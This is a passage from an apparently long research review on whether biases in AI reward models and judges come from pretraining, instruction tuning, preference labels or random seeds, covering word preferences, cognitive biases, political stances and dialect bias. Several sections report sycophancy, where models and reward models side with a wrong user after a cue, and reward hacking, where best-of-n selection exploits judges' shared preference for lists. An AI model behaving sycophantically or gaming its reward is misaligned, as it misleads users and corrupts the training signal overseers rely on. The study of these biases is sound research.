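A widening gap between the judges is easier to explain by the overlap described in the previous section than by labels gradually removing the values a judge inherits from its parent model. If Qwen represents communion words and good answers in similar ways, labels that reward good answers will also raise the scores of communion words. The difference between the judges would still come from the starting model, but the Qwen judge would have acquired part of its preference during reward training. Comparing Qwen's log-probabilities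 with its judge's scores at each checkpoint could separate the inherited part from the part that training added.

Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly over agency and communion after training on the largest dataset in the comparison, about 632,000 pairs. Other researchers had trained these "generalizable reward models" on those pairs and then on Skywork. Their method keeps the language model's original output layer and adds a loss term that preserves its ability to generate text. As Christian and colleagues acknowledge, this may well preserve the model's word preferences too, so these models can't show what 632,000 pairs would do under the ordinary loss.

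Three of the ten public reward models in the earlier evidence are of this type, including both models in the "love" and "freedom" pair. The best-known example of an inherited preference therefore comes from models trained with a method designed to keep some of the starting model intact. The researchers' own judges, trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, are better evidence of inheritance, even though the gap between them is smaller.

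### How much of this is pretraining?

The researchers trained all their own judges from chat models, so the training experiments can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the later stages. Only the log-probability comparison includes pretrained models, and it covers one from each family. Even if a pretrained model's lean had no connection with that of its chat version, the difference between Llama and Gemma would be in the same direction before and after instruction tuning about half the time by chance.

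Christian and colleagues' 2025 paper lists the twenty most probable first tokens for each Gemma model, and these lists suggest that the later stages of training changed quite a lot. "Love" is first for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B but is missing from the pretrained version's list, which consists mainly of sentence openers such as "The" and "Well". At 27 billion parameters, the pretrained version already puts "Love" first, but its list also includes "Pizza", "God" and "Chocolate", which are all missing from the chat version's list. Part of the difference arises because a pretrained model has not learned to reply with one word. The test on 82 nouns avoids that problem by ignoring sentence openers. Still, if a preference is weak in the pretrained model and dominant in the chat model, much of its strength would come from later training.

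Researchers could train the same judges from the pretrained checkpoints, as Ahrabian and colleagues did to study accuracy. If the agency and communion gap were about the same size, instruction tuning could not have contributed much to it.

Single-word answers are a significant limitation. Preference datasets consist mostly of full-length answers, and probably few pairs compare "Freedom" with "Love". By the argument of the previous section, the starting model therefore influences such a comparison much more than the labels do directly. Exhaustive token search thus tests judges where inherited tendencies should be strongest, and probably overstates how much two judges would disagree about ordinary answers. It can also turn up tokens that are far from ordinary language. By the end of training, the Qwen judge's five highest-scoring tokens included "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment that probably comes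 from the warranty disclaimers in software licences.

Christian and colleagues reply that their results hold across 54 prompts and that longer answers show the same patterns. Their evidence on longer answers comes from the 2025 paper, which used an algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient to search for high-scoring sequences by repeatedly swapping tokens. It found "** LOVE **" and "** LIFE." among the best short answers. But the two-token and three-token searches used only one reward model, which was based on Gemma. Those searches show that the model's high scores for love extend beyond single tokens. Testing the difference between families would require running the same search on a matched Llama judge or, better, having both judges score pairs of ordinary answers that differ in how much they stress independence or relationships.

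The in-house judges were small, at 2 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers point out that the public reward models went up to 27 billion and the log-ratio comparisons up to 70 billion. This reasonably answers whether the difference exists in larger models, but not how many labels it would take to remove it from them, because the researchers varied the number of labels only for the small judges.

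They did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning might have closed the gap with fewer than 100,000 pairs. LoRA is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the difference also appears in public reward models from five developers with their own training recipes.

Tokenizers, which cut text into tokens, cause a subtler problem. The researchers limited the log-probability and log-ratio comparisons to tokens that both families have, but the two families may use the same token differently. The tokens that Llama favours over Gemma include "Har", "Lib" and "Wis", which are probably the beginnings of harmony, liberty and wisdom. If Gemma writes "Harmony" as one token and Llama writes it as two, the log-ratio will show a difference even where both models are equally likely to give that answer. Because "Harmony" is a communion word, the split would hide some of Llama's communion.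 Adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that spell a word would fix this, but it would take more computation.

None of these problems accounts for the results of the matched training runs. Two judges trained with the same labels and settings ranked the same words differently, and the direction of the difference agreed with the log-probabilities of their starting models. The paper has weaker support for the claim in its title that the difference comes from pretraining.

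### Related results from other groups

No one seems to have independently replicated the agency and communion result as of December 2026. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a concurrent study of chat models, also found that the starting model had a more persistent effect than the choice of feedback data.

The closest follow-up on reward models, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), examines other biases. It tests reward models that Skywork trained with one pipeline on both Llama and Qwen, along with a Llama-based reward model from AllenAI. One test adds a wrong answer to the user's message and counts how often the reward model then favours that answer, using only questions the model got right without the suggestion. Another attaches the words "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to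 an answer and measures the correlation between the level the reward model prefers and whether it gets the question right, with a higher correlation being better.

| Reward model (8 billion parameters) | Agreement with a wrong user | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, on Llama | 31% | 0.35 |
| Skywork, on Qwen | 24% | 0.18 |
| AllenAI, on Llama | 58% | 0.27 |

Replacing Llama with Qwen in the Skywork pipeline changed agreement with users who were wrong by 7 points, while keeping Llama and changing the pipeline changed it by about 27 points. For confidence, the starting model mattered more, with a difference of 0.17 between starting models and 0.08 between pipelines. Because the starting model can matter more than later training for one bias and much less for another, the agency and communion result is a poor guide to judges' biases in general.

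There is no AllenAI model on Qwen, so the comparison has only three of the four combinations needed to check whether the effect of the starting model depends on the pipeline. The questions used to test agreement with wrong users also varied between models, because each model had to answer them correctly first. Size mattered too, as a Qwen-based Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with wrong users 43% of the time, 19 percentage points more than the 8-billion version. Each pipeline also combines preference labels, training settings and a random seed, which Fein and colleagues did not vary separately.

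## Experiments that swap training data and random seeds

The comparison of Skywork and AllenAI judges lacked one of the four combinations of starting model and data, and it did not vary the random seed separately. A factorial experiment avoids both problems by training every combination, ideally with several random seeds. Three groups have run experiments along these lines, but only one, at Google, trained judges. The other two tuned chat models and recorded the models' own choices, so their results apply more to prompted judges than to reward models.

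### Cross-tuning OLMo and T5

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, began with two pretrained models whose usual instruction data is public. OLMo-7B is usually tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5-11B on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They tuned each model on each dataset separately, which they call cross-tuning, and ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, producing 12 models. The seed sets the order of the training examples and the initial values of any new weights.

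The study tested each model for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring and loss aversion. Each test compares the model's answers to a neutral control question and to a treatment question, which adds something that should not affect the answer. In one anchoring test, the control question asks a manager what share of testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The treatment question first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, and it is positive when the model errs in the same direction as people do. A model that answers 50% in the control and 70% in the treatment scores 20/70, or about 0.29. For two of the biases, the score is a difference in proportions, so a model that picks the tempting option in 90% of treatment questions and 70% of control questions scores 0.20.

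A model's 32 scores form its bias vector, a point in 32-dimensional space. If biases come mainly from pretraining, models that share a pretrained model should lie close together. The silhouette score measures this. For each model, let a be its average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from those in the other group. The silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, averaged over all the models. It is 1 if all the models in each group lie at a single point, and about 0 if models are about as far from their own group as from the other.

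| Models grouped by | Silhouette | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The pretrained model mattered more than the instruction data. Models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer together than models with different pretraining, while sharing instruction data brought models less than 4% closer. When it used the more detailed scores for individual scenarios, a clustering program with no information about the models' origins also sorted them by pretrained model, with two exceptions.

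But a silhouette of 0.104 means the two groups are very loose, and it doesn't show that pretraining explains most of the bias. Itzhak and colleagues published the scores of all 12 models, so we can do the same variance calculation on real data that we did on the invented table of four judges. Summed over the 32 biases, the pretrained model accounts for about 20% of the variance, the instruction data for 13%, the interaction between them for 11%, and the random seed for the other 56%. The paper doesn't give these percentages. An arbitrary split of the 12 models into two equal groups would account for about 9% by chance. After subtracting what seed noise alone would contribute, the effect of the pretrained model is about twice that of the instruction data.

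The paper calls the variation between seeds moderate, but for some biases it was large. The three T5 models tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias, although all three scored 0.51 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. If the experiment had used only one seed per combination, it could easily have given a different answer for that bias.

The averages over three seeds also show that the 32 biases don't share one origin:

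| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

Changing the model made a large difference to the framing effect (preferring a "90% survival rate" to a "10% mortality rate") and belief bias (judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is), while changing the data made almost none. Negativity bias instead varied with the data, although its scores differed so much between seeds that this could be chance. Training on Tulu-2 rather than Flan made the endowment score much more negative in OLMo but slightly less negative in T5, so the data's effect on that score depended on the model.

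Swapping OLMo for T5 in this experiment also changes several things besides the pretraining text. The models differ in architecture and size, and T5 learned to fill in missing stretches of text instead of always predicting the next token. The researchers acknowledge that they had only two models with different architectures, and the 12 tuned copies come from only two pretraining runs.

The researchers tuned with LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to reduce computation. Both choices could have made the instruction data look less important than it is. The LoRA-tuned copies recovered at least 85% of the original models' gains on MMLU, but their averaged bias scores correlated only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the fully tuned originals. For example, the original Flan-T5 had a status-quo bias of 0.86, while the three copies averaged 0.19.

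A replication avoids the LoRA problem by using six models that other groups had fully tuned. Three came from Llama-2-7B and three from Mistral-7B, and each was tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Grouping by pretrained model gave a silhouette of 0.096, compared with 0.014 for instruction data and −0.001 for random groups. The agreement with the main result is encouraging, but there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so the split by pretrained model would have a one-in-ten chance of scoring highest even if pretraining had no effect.

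### Biases that appear after instruction tuning

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning often introduced or strengthened biases. One test measured the certainty effect, a preference for a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, even though the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 after tuning. GPT-3's rose from 0.00 to 0.24 with instruction tuning, and to 0.67 in a later version also trained on human feedback. Tuning also raised T5's score for belief bias from −0.03 to 0.50.

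Both findings can be true because the earlier paper measured how much a bias changed during tuning, while cross-tuning measured which tuned models resemble each other. If Tulu-2 and Flan both strengthen a bias in both models, the increase cancels out of the cross-tuning comparison. For example, one form of belief bias that was not among the 32 rose from 0.00 to 0.53 in the original OLMo and from 0.03 to 0.39 in T5.

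A score near zero in a pretrained model is also ambiguous, because a model that guesses at random scores zero too. The pretrained models tended to reply with more questions, so the researchers had to infer their choices from the probabilities of the possible answers, while the tuned models usually wrote down a choice. Some of the increase could come from tuned models understanding the task better. The 2025 paper proposes that pretraining leaves a "latent bias" that tuning brings out, but it assumed this in its causal diagram and did not measure it.

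*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) offers more direct evidence for such a mechanism. It studies how models abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B". In most of the models tested, four types of cue worked largely through the same few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text). The pretrained models already had this circuit. Tuning a pretrained model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, was enough to activate these heads in chat format. This suggests that instruction data can bring out a bias that the data doesn't contain.

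*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reaches a different conclusion, attributing similar biases largely to later training. It found that most pretrained models rarely follow the cues and have only a weak internal signal of them. The prompt format may explain part of the disagreement, since Gupta and colleagues found that most pretrained models follow cues when the prompt is plain text.

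Whether a preference comes from pretraining may also depend on how robust it is. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked an instruction-tuned OLMo 3 model to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a popular butterfly, and then put the same questions in everyday settings. Of the preferences that best survived the rewording, 62% matched the pretrained model's favourite answer, compared with 21% of those that survived least.

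### When the training method matters more than the model

In both cross-tuning experiments, the models learned by imitating example answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, also varied the training method. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers, and built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained pretrained versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo on these sets in five ways, all of which began with imitation. Some then added direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model; GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning; or both.

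When most of the training examples on a question took one group's side, the models sided with that group even more often than the examples did. The training route affected the size of this exaggeration more than the choice of pretrained model did. The experiment favored the labels, since the training sets contained 25 rewordings of each covered question. The models' answers shifted less on questions outside the training sets, which fits the argument that labels correct a tendency most reliably where they contain the relevant contrast.

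In another experiment, the researchers gave 11 copies of Llama different political leanings and then tried to remove those leanings. Training the copies further to imitate a balanced set of answers brought all of them close to neutral. DPO on a balanced set left them close to where they had started, and a copy with an extreme leaning needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral.

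The formula for training with a KL penalty predicts this difference. If half the labels favour each answer, neither answer earns more reward, so the best solution is the starting model. Imitation has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so it shifts the model towards the mix of answers in the data. Whether a prompted judge keeps a political leaning from its earlier training may therefore depend on the method used to remove it, even if the new data is perfectly balanced. However, the leaning in this experiment came from tuning, so its persistence is evidence about the order of training and not about pretraining in particular.

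### Honesty, kindness and the starting model

Murthy and colleagues swapped preference data between chat models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of two feedback datasets with each of two algorithms, for eight combinations. One dataset, UltraFeedback, contains AI feedback on qualities such as truthfulness. The other, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, contains human feedback emphasizing helpfulness and harmlessness. The algorithms were DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model.

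To measure the models' values, the researchers borrowed a psychological model of polite speech. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake that the speaker privately rates at one star out of five. The language model picks what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The psychological model assumes that the speaker weighs up three goals, called utilities:

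- Informational utility is high if the listener can work out the true rating.
- Social utility is high if the remark leads the listener to believe that the rating is good.
- Presentational utility is high if the listener sees the speaker as having the intended balance of honesty and kindness.

Calling a one-star cake "amazing" serves the social goal and fails the informational one. "Not amazing" is a typical human compromise, because it hints at the truth while showing that the speaker cares about the baker's feelings. The total value of a remark is

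U = w_inf · U_inf + w_soc · U_soc + w_pre · U_pre

and the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(αU), where a larger α means that the speaker picks the best option more consistently. The researchers worked backwards from each model's choices to estimate the three weights. They also estimated how honest, as opposed to kind, the speaker wants to appear, on a scale from 0 to 1.

All of these values changed most in the first quarter of preference training. UltraFeedback led to a higher informational weight than HH-RLHF in both models, and HH-RLHF led to a higher social weight, which fits what the datasets emphasize. But the two models did not converge. Qwen kept a higher informational weight and a lower presentational weight than Llama under both datasets and both algorithms. The value for how honest the speaker wants to appear was a partial exception. Under PPO, it ended near 0.7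 in all four combinations, while under DPO it ended close to 1 in Qwen and stayed more balanced in Llama.

The PPO runs are a weaker test of the feedback than the DPO runs. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, whose training data included parts of both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Changing the dataset changed the prompts and the example answers that the models imitated before PPO, but ArmoRM still scored their answers. The DPO runs learned directly from each dataset's preference pairs, and the choice of dataset made a larger difference to the social weight there than in the PPO runs.

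Each run also made only one pass through the data, so the models might have converged with more training, as the Llama and Gemma judges mostly did on agency and communion. Both starting models were already instruction-tuned, so Qwen's bluntness could come from Alibaba's later training rather than from its pretraining text.

The researchers also did not ask these models to grade answers. They included a third-person version of the task, in which the model says what somebody else would tell the baker, as a stand-in for an AI judge. But this version still asks for a prediction about speech, and a model might expect people to say "not amazing" yet, as a judge, give the highest mark to a blunter reply.

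### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

Of the three experiments, only the oldest trained judges. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference labels, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models of each size for each task. Any two of those 25 differed either in their fine-tuning run alone or in both their pretraining and fine-tuning runs.

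On ordinary test data the 25 judges looked interchangeable. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they picked the better of two summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Their differences appeared in best-of-n selection, where a language model writes n answers and the judge chooses one. The table gives the percentage of cases in which two of the largest judges chose the same summary:

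| Number of summaries | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Judges for a chat assistant showed a similar pattern. They chose the same answer out of 32 in 47% of cases when they shared a pretraining run and in 35% when they did not.

The judges also scored the winning summary differently. The best of 64 summaries averaged 2.88 from the judge that chose it, compared with 0.67 for a summary picked at random. Other judges from that judge's pretraining run gave the winner 2.63 on average, and judges from other runs gave it 2.35. The winner's gain over a random summary was 89% as large with judges from the same run and 76% as large with judges from other runs. Part of a judge's scoring is therefore specific to its pretraining run, and judges from the same run tend to make the same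 errors.

All the pretraining runs used the same recipe, architecture and corpus, a large collection of web text called C4, but they still produced different tendencies. A judge's preference that comes from pretraining may therefore reflect how one run happened to turn out rather than anything in the corpus. However, no run got through all of C4, and the seed determined both the initial weights and which sample of the text each run saw, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Searching the corpus for the origin of a judge's preference could fail in either case.

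The fine-tuning seed also mattered. Among the largest judges, those that differed only in this seed agreed on the best of 64 summaries 43% of the time, and those that also differed in pretraining run agreed 26% of the time. The smallest judges from the same pretraining run agreed 59% of the time, so the fine-tuning seed mattered more in the largest models. All the judges were trained on the same labels, so the labels did not determine many of the choices between good summaries.

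Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether a panel of judges is harder to fool than a single judge. With 64 summaries to choose from, five judges from different pretraining runs picked one that beat the original model's summary 90.0% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for five judges from the same run and 85.3% for a single judge. But the judges from different runs still shared a preference for lists. When the researchers used that panel to train a chat assistant, about half of the assistant's answers came to contain lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the labeled data. Only the seed changed between pretraining runs, while the corpus, architecture and labels stayed the same, so the experiment can't show which of those three produced the shared preference.

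### Later work on seeds

Researchers have since repeated pretraining with other kinds of language model, though mostly without turning the resulting models into judges. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing set of five, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Most runs followed a very similar course, but a few were outliers. A researcher with only one run of a model can't tell whether that run is an outlier.

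Overall similarity can also hide differences in particular words. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-token probabilities differed between models trained with different seeds. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. The models agreed more on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. One-word tests of values rely on content words, and no second run of Llama or Gemma is public, so it is unknown how much of a difference such as "freedom" versus "love" would survive a new seed.

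Two results on judges support the idea that a shared starting model leads to shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Malik and colleagues found that reward models lean slightly towards answers written by the language model they were built on, and the lean remained after they separated the judges by training data.

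Fine-tuning can make judges disagree even when they share every pretrained weight. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared one frozen copy of Gemma and the same labels, so only their heads differed. The variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4. This probably overstates their disagreement, because the preference labels don't determine the overall level of each judge's scores.

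No one has yet combined the seed experiments with label swaps. As recently as August 2026, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proposed a study comparing judges that share a pretrained checkpoint, judges with different pretraining seeds, and judges from different developers. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained models, so anyone could train them on two contrasting sets of labels and see whether a preference changes with the labels, the pretraining run, or neither. This experiment would be limited to models of at most 3 billion parameters, but it would hold the architecture and the corpus constant, which neither cross-tuning nor a comparison of Llama with Gemma can do.

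## Bias measured at each stage of training

Many of the judges in the previous sections started from chat models, so instruction tuning may account for some of the effect attributed to pretraining. To find out, researchers can compare checkpoints of a single model from successive stages of training, either testing each one directly or training a judge from each on the same labels. Few developers release such checkpoints, so much of the evidence comes from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and from Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on it.

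### Judges trained from successive checkpoints

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models while building RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the judge usually must pick the one correct answer out of four. For each starting checkpoint, they reported the best run on a mixture of about 350,000 labelled pairs. Ahrabian and colleagues trained judges from the same checkpoints on about 7,000 pairs and tested them on the original RewardBench.

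| Starting checkpoint | RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues) | RewardBench (Ahrabian and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 72.9 |
| Tülu 3 after instruction tuning | 68.2 | 84.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 68.7 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 80.2 |
| Meta's chat version | 72.8 | 83.2 |

In both studies, every later checkpoint was a better starting point than the pretrained model. Instruction tuning added 3.3 points in the first study and 11.3 in the second. The gain may have been smaller in the first because Malik and colleagues used about fifty times as many labels, which may have taught the judge some of what instruction tuning otherwise would have. This is only a guess, since the two benchmarks are also quite different.

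The studies found different effects from the stages after instruction tuning. Ahrabian and colleagues found a loss of 4 points by the end of Tülu 3's training and suggest that aligning a model with human preferences slightly damages its other abilities. Malik and colleagues found almost no change in the average, although factuality rose from 73.3 to 76.4 and safety fell from 89.8 to 86.4. Mathematics was another exception to the averages, as the judge built on the pretrained Llama scored 61.2, compared with 57.9 for the one built on the instruction-tuned Tülu 3.

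Changing the preference labels could affect scores more than changing the checkpoint. When training started from the instruction-tuned Tülu 3, replacing Tülu's own preference pairs with Skywork's raised the score for recognizing on-topic answers from 71.3 to 93.7 and lowered the factuality score from 74.3 to 62.9. No two checkpoints from the pretrained Llama to the finished Tülu 3 differed by more than 6 points on either test.

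Malik and colleagues report two results that come closer to measuring bias than accuracy does. One is from a test with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which have several equally good answers. A judge loses marks if its scores for the correct answers are spread more widely than the gap between correct and incorrect ones, so an arbitrary preference for "red" would count against it. The test score was 54.1 for the judge built on the pretrained Llama, 60.6 for the one built on Llama after Tülu 3's instruction tuning, and 76.4 for the one built on Meta's chat version. But the test score also depends on ranking every correct answer above every incorrect one, so the rise doesn't prove that arbitrary preferences got weaker.

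The judges also leaned slightly towards answers from their own starting model. Judges built on Tülu 3 ranked Tülu's answers higher than judges built on Meta's chat models did, while judges built on Meta's chat models ranked Llama's answers higher. Tülu 3 and Meta's chat models share the same pretrained Llama, so pretraining can't explain this difference. The judges' own preference data doesn't explain it either, so the likely source is the training between those two stages.

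Ahrabian and colleagues also looked for an effect of pretraining data. Because most developers keep their corpora secret, they took a million documents from a public corpus, including code, books and Wikipedia articles, and measured the average log-probability each model assigned to the opening tokens. They treated a high value as a sign that the model had trained on that text. When they added these averages to a formula that predicts a judge's accuracy from four benchmark scores and the model's size, the average error fell from 3.2% to 1.7%. But a more capable model tends to assign higher probabilities to all kinds of text, so the averages may have improved the prediction by measuring general ability.

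### Instruction tuning and a model's stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured models' opinions rather than their accuracy. They put pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through instruction tuning and then preference training, saving checkpoints along the way. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions, five times each, on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. In a check of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with its classifications 92% of the time.

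Instruction tuning changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. These changes match the training data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

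As with the GPT-4o answers in Tülu 3's instruction data, some of the neutrality in WildChat may go back to OpenAI's preference labels.

The researchers then trained the instruction-tuned models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO, a method similar to DPO that needs no reference model. Their conclusion that common preference data barely changes a model's stances seems a little too strong. On climate change, PPO with UltraFeedback raised support by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27, both more than the 0.15 that Alpaca added on immigration. DPO raised support by at most 0.07 on abortion, immigration or climate change, but it lowered neutrality by 0.10 to 0.13.

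In both preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took a similar stance and differed mostly in style. If the argument about missing contrasts is right, such labels should do little to correct a stance. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a supportive and an opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the labels favoured the supportive answers, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. When the labels favoured the opposed answers, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, and PPO lowered support by only 0.02. PPO moved the stances further when the researchers weakened its KL penalty, so the penalty probably held the model near its starting point.

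These results describe models that answer questions, not judges. A model that stays neutral when asked about immigration could still, as a judge, score an essay supporting immigration higher than one opposing it. The PPO runs used reward models trained on the same labels, but we can infer little about those reward models from the chat models' stances, because the KL penalty could have kept a chat model's stances from changing whatever the reward. Bhatia and colleagues also left the effect of pretraining to future work. A stance that a model kept from pretraining through every later stage would not show up as drift.

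### Dialect in reward models and their labels

Researchers have measured dialect bias in pretrained models, preference datasets and finished reward models, although no single experiment has covered all three. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, in *Rejected Dialects*. They removed programming questions from RewardBench and used a set of rules to translate the questions and answers in the remaining 1,843 examples into the dialect. Some rules change the grammar, turning "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?", while others change the spelling to reflect pronunciation.

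All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often after translation. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models. On a question about a PIN, one reward model preferred a refusal before translation but preferred an answer that gave out a PIN after it.

All 17 models also gave higher scores to text in mainstream English than to the same text in African American Language, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Even when the question was in African American Language, every model preferred a reply in mainstream English.

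Results were much less consistent on text written by people. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets in African American Language with human-written mainstream versions. Six reward models significantly preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred the original and two showed no significant preference. Neither dataset is ideal. Linguistics students who speak African American Language rated one of the two sets of translation rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the judges may have been penalizing unnatural English as well as dialect. The tweets are natural, but the judges scored them without a question, which is very different from the task they were trained for.

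Four of the 17 reward models share a pretrained model, Llama 3 8B. On the human-written pairs, their preferences for mainstream English were 0.25, 0.05, −0.03 and −0.26 standard deviations, so they differed even in direction. Any of the differences in their later training could be responsible.

To find out whether the preference data contained African American Language, Mire and colleagues sampled up to 30,000 texts from each public preference dataset. They scored the texts with a classifier trained on tweets and the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods where people posted them. The public training data for the reward models had average scores between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for human-written examples of the dialect. The classifier isn't very sensitive, since it gave answers machine-translated into the dialect only 0.10. Still, the untranslated RewardBench answers scored 0.06, so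 the preference datasets look much like ordinary mainstream text.

If African American Language is this rare in the labels, a judge has few pairs from which to learn to tell good answers from bad ones in it, and Mire and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the drop in accuracy. There are also few pairs to correct any bias against the dialect that the judge inherited from its starting model. Both explanations are plausible, and testing only finished judges can't separate them. Labels that favor polished mainstream prose could also have created a bias that the starting model didn't have.

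### The same dialect before and after instruction tuning

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested pretrained models as well as reward models. It used about 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both mainstream English and African American Language with the same meaning. Yang measured the loss (average negative log-probability per token) of nine pretrained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on each version. All nine had a higher loss on African American Language, by 0.47 to 0.66 nats and by about 0.56 on average. A typical token was therefore roughly 1.75 times less probable in that version (e^0.56 ≈ 1.75).

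Part of this gap could come from the tokenizer, which tends to cut African American Language into more pieces. Yang therefore fed the text to nine chat models one character at a time. Their predictions were still more uncertain for the African American Language version in 93% of the pairs, so at least part of the gap comes from the models' weights.

If reward models inherited this difficulty simply as lower scores for less familiar text, they should all favour mainstream English. Yang had ten reward models score the same correct answer twice, once after the mainstream question and once after the African American Language question. Five gave significantly higher scores after the mainstream question, three did so after the African American Language question, and two showed no significant difference.

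The table shows six of the ten. A positive gap means a higher score after the mainstream question. Reward models use different scales, so the last column gives each average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps, which can be calculated from Yang's test statistics.

| Developer | Starting model | Average gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | Llama 8B, pretrained | +0.41 | +0.35 |
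| Ai2 | Llama 8B, chat | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| Skywork | Llama 3B, chat | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Skywork | Llama 8B, chat | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Skywork | Qwen 4B, chat | +0.32 | +0.22 |
| Skywork | Qwen 8B, chat | +0.48 | +0.42 |

Judging by their names, the two Ai2 reward models are the ones from Malik and colleagues' study that scored 64.9 and 72.8 on RewardBench 2. Starting from the chat version of Llama instead of the pretrained version made the judge about 8 points more accurate. It also reversed the dialect gap, leaving it nearly as large. Both judges descend from the same pretrained Llama, which predicted African American Language less accurately, so that difficulty alone can't determine which dialect a judge scores higher.

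The direction of the gap also depended on the subject. Averaged over the ten reward models, the gap was +0.43 for programming problems, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning, with no significant difference for mathematics. Yang reports that the gap changed direction between subjects in all ten models. A general bias against unfamiliar text would not produce these reversals.

The starting model may still matter indirectly. Skywork's two Qwen-based judges favoured the mainstream questions, while its two Llama-based judges showed no clear preference or a slight one in the other direction. This could happen if dialect and answer quality overlap differently in the two families' representations, so that similar training has different side effects. But all four judges started from chat models, so the overlap could have arisen during instruction tuning.

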